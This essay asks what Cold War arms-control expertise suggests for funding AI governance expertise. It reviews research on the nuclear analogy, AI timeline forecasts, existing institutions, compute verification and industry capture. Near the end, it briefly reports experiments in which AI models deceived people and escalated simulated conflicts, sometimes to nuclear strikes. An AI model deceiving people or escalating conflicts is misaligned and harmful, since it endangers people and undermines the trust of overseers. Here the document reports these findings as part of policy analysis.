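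In late September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and that he expected them to be long because the subject requires "expert-level negotiations" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Peskov had a political reason to say so, but the history supports him. The formal SALT talks lasted two and a half years, even though many of the Americans had studied the subject for a decade beforehand and the treaty covered only two countries.

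The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that nuclear risks should be reduced, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet. They have not opened negotiations on limits. If they do, their experts will have to learn the old theory and also revise it. Suppose three countries each keep 100 missiles in hardened silos, and an attacking warhead has a 0.2 chance of destroying its target. If each attacker fires one warhead at each silo, a country attacked by one rival keeps 80 missiles, but a country attacked by both keeps 64. Three countries cannot each have as many missiles as the other two combined, so if all three want that, equal limits like those in the ABM Treaty would leave them all dissatisfied.

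## What the precedent suggests for AI governance expertise

People who want governments to prepare for advanced AI often cite the arms controllers as a reason to start early. They argue that leaders who suddenly need a policy choose from existing ideas, and that the people and concepts behind those ideas take a decade or more to develop. They also expect governments to soon face AI decisions as serious as those about nuclear weapons, so they conclude that foundations, universities and governments should fund AI governance expertise now. This expertise includes the people, concepts and institutions needed to advise on, negotiate and check rules for advanced AI.

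The Cold War is evidence about how long ideas take to develop and how they reach governments. It cannot show when AI will require decisions from governments, and its lessons apply to AI only where the two cases are alike.

### How AI researchers use nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of the comparison's usefulness, which remains even if the two are very different. Nuclear strategy supplies a vocabulary for describing rivalry. Failures such as the Baruch Plan show the risk of proposals that would lock in one country's lead. And because officials once seriously considered giving atomic energy to an international authority, bold proposals for AI are easier to discuss.

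This defence does not apply to the case for funding experts. That case rests on a prediction that an AI counterpart of RAND would be worth funding, which is reliable only to the extent that the two cases are alike. Hatz also included only works that draw recommendations from a nuclear example, so her sample favours writers who find the comparison useful. She discusses expert communities only briefly, mainly as something to rely on where formal verification is too difficult.

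Maas (2019), in *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, argues more directly that organised communities of experts ("epistemic communities") can "catalyze" arms control. A chemical catalyst speeds up a reaction that could happen without it, which fits the record of 1963 fairly well and that of 1972 less well. Maas also expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", which complex systems produce even without gross negligence, and therefore thinks promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

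*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI researchers should develop ways of verifying limits on military AI, study how adversaries' systems might cooperate, and learn how arms control specialists think about deterrence and stability. It recommends Pugwash as an example. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, and addressed the paper to a leading machine learning conference.

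The arms controllers' history supports part of this advice. Ruina's experience of missile defence research strengthened his case against missile defence, but the theory he relied on came largely from Schelling and Wohlstetter. Technical researchers are probably necessary for AI arms control, but they should not expect to lead it alone.

### Whether the ideas must come first

The hotline is the best evidence that it helps to have ideas ready before leaders want them. In 1958, though, the Western team for the Geneva talks worked out a common view within weeks because it already had people who understood bombers, radar and missiles. The precedent therefore supports early investment in people more strongly than early investment in finished proposals.

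AI governance already has many proposals. Wallsten describes a California bill that would have required safety measures before companies trained large models, an order by President Biden requiring developers to report such models, and a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park, Britain, in 2023. California's governor vetoed the bill, President Trump revoked the order, and the summits shifted toward economic themes. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, Britain because the text did too little on governance and security, and the United States because the text leaned too far toward regulation.

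Wallsten blames a lack of shared concepts. He notes that "AI safety" can mean making systems pursue the goals people intend, testing them for dangerous abilities, making deployed products reliable, or designing institutions to govern developers. A better vocabulary would shorten some arguments, but it probably would not have saved the bill or the order, since many opponents understood both measures well enough and disagreed with them. Wallsten himself says the analytical gap he sees may really be the lack of a well-defined problem. After Hiroshima, people knew what an atomic bomb could do, whereas governments still disagree about which AI risks are serious.

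Waiting for agreement has a drawback, however. Wallsten cites the economist Steven Callander, who describes regulating a new industry as a race. Policymakers need time to learn, but during that time the industry gains the political power to shape the rules in its favour.

Governments are also more willing to accept strict rules at some times than at others. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight, not even a procedure for raising complaints. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues infer that verification needs a moment when rivals trust each other and both feel vulnerable. The trust condition fits the 1990s better than 1972, when Washington and Moscow chose limits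 that each could check by satellite because they did not trust each other. But if moments that favour verification are rare and short, governments that already have trained negotiators are more likely to use them.

### Whether preparation takes a decade

The Cold War intervals ran from about 3 to 26 years, depending on the start and end points chosen. Wallsten asks for an institute that can work for a decade or more, but his proposed schedule has it producing its basic frameworks by its fourth or fifth year. That is fast but possible if the scholars arrive with relevant skills, as Schelling did.

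AI governance also has earlier work to build on. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied long-term risks from technology, opened in 2005. By 2020 the field had had fifteen years to develop, but Wallsten thinks it still lacks its basic concepts. He may underrate the field, or time alone may not produce a theory. Nuclear strategy also moved slowly until officials asked the experts for answers. If AI governance follows the same pattern, a year of research will be worth more after governments start asking for answers than before.

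### When governments may need the experts

Forecasts of when AI will match human professionals differ by decades. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

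Their group, the AI Futures Project, had previously expected this milestone later. Its most bullish member had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and it attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself.

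The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave much later dates. The panel, which included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, was asked in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050.

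A fifteen-year programme that started in January 2027 would finish at the start of 2042. The table shows how much of the programme could be completed under each forecast.

| Forecast | Year | How much of the fifteen years would be complete |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher likely | 2027 | Less than 1 year |
| Expert panel, 25 per cent chance of AGI if it comes this century | 2039 | About 12 years |
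| Superforecasters, median on the same condition | 2047 | All of it, with 5 years to spare |
| Expert panel, median on the same condition | 2050 | All of it, with 8 years to spare |
| Expert panel, 75 per cent chance on the same condition | 2065 | All of it, with 23 years to spare |

Even on the panel's slower forecast, the programme could finish too late. Interpolating between that forecast's dates, and allowing for the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not come this century, gives about a one in four chance that AGI arrives before 2042.

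Part of the gap exists because the two groups were forecasting different things. A company might use a superhuman AI researcher internally well before anyone could sell an affordable system that outperforms most professionals. But AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would be at least as capable as the panel's definition requires, so the different definitions alone cannot explain a gap of two decades.

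Recent evidence suggests that the panel's dates are too late. The median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

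The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A forecast that changes this much within months is a poor basis, on its own, for decisions about ten-year grants.

If the AI Futures Project is right, a new research institute will have little effect before the critical period begins. The useful steps would be to move people who already understand AI, inspection and treaty law into government and have them draft agreements now. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and officials would need these experts immediately to negotiate that agreement. If the panel is right, a new institute could train a generation of specialists before the critical period. Funders who are unsure can do both,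 since seconding existing experts costs much less than building an institute.

The nuclear experts developed their theory after the bomb was built but in time for the arms control treaties. Expertise that matures after powerful AI arrives could therefore still be useful if a long period of bargaining follows. Lifland and colleagues fear there will be no such period, because AI researchers could quickly build stronger systems that nobody knows how to control.

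### What exists in 2026

Wallsten compiled an inventory of AI governance bodies in March 2026. The table gives the ones closest to the Cold War institutions.

| Institution | Founded | Funding | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | About £1 million a year before 2018, then a grant of up to £13.3 million | Closed in April 2024 |
| Partnership on AI, founded by technology companies | 2016 | Not public | More than 126 partner organisations |
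| Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain | 2018 | £5 million over five years, plus later support | Research on data and AI ethics |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | 2019 | More than $100 million in total through 2025 | Policy research, mainly on security |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | 2023 | £100 million | Has tested at least 16 AI models before release |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States | 2023 | $10 million | Renamed in June 2025, with a mission focused on standards |

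The field is not obviously underfunded by Cold War standards. The British institute's £100 million is probably more than the whole community of nuclear strategists and advisers cost in a year, at today's prices. However, most of it pays for testing models, which is closer to the Vela seismology programme than to the seminars in Cambridge. Wallsten counts parts of RAND among the groups doing useful work on strategy, but complains that such work is fragmented and depends on short grants. In 2024 RAND published an argument that governments could become more afraid of each other because they cannot observe one another's AI capabilities, much the same problem that Schelling studied in 1958.

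Wallsten uses the American and British government institutes as warnings. The American one lost its original purpose in less than two years, after a change of president. The British example is weaker. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, which suggests a narrower remit, but Wallsten gives no evidence that it lost money or staff. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute although its research was influential. According to Wallsten, it fitted badly into the university's rules for managing faculty and degree programmes. PSAC also disappeared when a president stopped wanting its advice, so an institute meant to last 15 years needs both money and protection from its host.

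The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a counterpart to Pugwash for Chinese and Western scientists, first met in Britain in October 2023. Pugwash was most successful at helping each side hear the other's objections, and these meetings could do the same. The Chinese side depends less on foreign ideas than Soviet scientists did in 1964. China's 2025 *Global AI Governance Action Plan* stresses national sovereignty and help for countries with less capacity, and China has proposed an international AI organisation.

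Cooperation on technical safety may be harder than dialogue. In a study that Hatz summarises, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple measures were easier to share than complex ones, which required experts to work together closely and so risked exposing each government's secrets.

An AI hotline would be the cheapest of the Cold War measures to copy. Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree on ways of communicating about AI accidents before deploying autonomous weapons. They cite a warning that it would be very difficult to calm the situation if a military AI accident looked like an attack. In 1961 the CIA worried that a leader could not always explain at once what his forces were doing. That problem would be more serious if even the engineers did not know why an AI system had acted,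 so governments would need technical staff on call as well as the hotline itself.

### A smaller RAND

Wallsten proposes a new independent institute to remedy the fragmentation. It would have 26 permanent staff, including ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, and host 20 to 30 visitors a year, at an annual cost of about $12 million. He would place it far from Washington and Brussels and organise it as a community of scholars who choose their own questions. It would model competition between AI developers, study incidents, and assess every year whether companies' safety policies restrain them. He suggests closing or redesigning it if it has not influenced any decisions within five years.

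The core of the Cold War community had perhaps ten times as many people and cost roughly three to six times as much in today's money. Fourteen scholars could still be enough to develop concepts, since only a handful of people worked out the theory of stability, but they would be too few to staff several governments' negotiating teams.

Wallsten also says that the institute would not need access to companies' models or training data, because Schelling and Wohlstetter did not need enriched uranium. This is the least convincing part of his plan. Both men relied on classified military information, and RAND's analysts misjudged the missile gap partly because they had lost access to the national intelligence estimates. An AI institute could reason about incentives from public information, but it would be prone to similar mistakes about what the newest systems can do.

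To keep the institute independent, Wallsten proposes that AI companies give it a $250 million endowment that they could never take back or direct. He acknowledges that founders influence an institution most when they choose its board and mandate, so an irrevocable gift would not remove the companies' influence entirely.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development. The arms controllers had to persuade a few officials who could cancel a weapon, such as Kennedy, who cancelled Nike Zeus. No official can cancel a commercial AI model unless a law provides that power. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute for such a law. Wallsten cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a categorical commitment not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, explaining that competition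 had made the commitment untenable.

One reply is that governments regulate private industries all the time. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a system, based on those for aviation and shipping, in which an international body would certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard and members would restrict trade with the rest. If they are right, AI governance needs experts in company law and safety regulation at least as much as strategists, and the Cambridge seminars are only a partial model for training them.

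Capabilities are also hard to count. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors checking compliance with a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI model, because researchers cannot yet reliably infer from its inner workings what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz also point to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which still has no verification system. Like AI, the technology had civilian uses, and many companies and laboratories had it.

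Researchers have responded by looking for something inspectors can count, usually the specialised computer chips used to train large models. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that, with preparation, checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents. Chips are physical objects and come from few suppliers, but they emit no radiation, so they are easier to hide than uranium. According to Wallsten, smugglers took at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips into China after April 2025. Anyone can also copy a trained model once a company releases it.

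The SALT limit on launchers also left both countries free to add warheads to each missile. A limit on chips would likewise leave developers free to get more ability out of each chip, as they are already doing. This weakens the proposals but doesn't defeat them, because a limit that loses force over several years could still provide time. The precedent also suggests that early money would help most in developing verification methods. Seismologists needed about a decade of funded experiments to learn to tell explosions from earthquakes, and Wallsten judges that methods for verifying AI agreements are still untested proposals.

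The theory of stability assumed two main rivals, but dozens of governments and thousands of companies now work on AI. Wallsten replies that researchers have better tools than Schelling had for studying many competing actors at once, such as computer simulations. Also, few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover much of the problem, though not the copies that others make later. Wan and colleagues suggest a different route for autonomous weapons. In 2007 a group of states that had tired of vetoes began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, with a deadline and with voting allowed. The treaty now has 111 signatories, so this route can win wide support, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed.

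AI also changes much faster than missiles did. The SALT talks took two and a half years, and in that time AI development could make the subject of a negotiation obsolete. Hatz notes that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. Experts can partly allow for the pace of change by writing rules that governments can update without a new treaty, or by limiting inputs to AI development instead of particular systems.

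Fujimoto and Benz suggest that AI models might eventually join the expert communities. This could speed up the work, but the suggestion fits poorly with the experiments they describe, in which models deceived people and escalated simulated conflicts, sometimes to nuclear strikes.

The last difficulty is that AI experts may depend on the industry they advise. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that they are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists in government programmes were. But Benjamin Wilson has documented that many of the nuclear scientists also consulted for weapons contractors, so the contrast is smaller than McNamara suggests.

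In August 2026 J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology independently of the industry, applied Wilson's book to AI. He suspects that "safety" and "alignment", like "stability" before them, may be words that insiders can define to suit themselves. He advises readers to ask how experts got their inside knowledge and who benefits from what they say. He also suggests that some well-funded scientists who warn of future catastrophes may be trying to create a lasting source of jobs and influence. He admits that independent researchers like him also have a financial interest, since they want paid positions auditing AI.

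Matias's suspicion is a good reason for the field to find more sources of funding, though it cannot establish whether a particular warning is true. Wallsten points out that the Georgetown centre relies mainly on one philanthropic funder, and he proposes that the AI companies endow his own institute. Matias would rather have people with secure jobs in government, universities, non-profit organisations and auditing firms check AI products, as others already do for medicines and cars. Such auditors would be less likely than strategists to invent a new theory of stability, but they could tell a government whether a company was keeping its promises.
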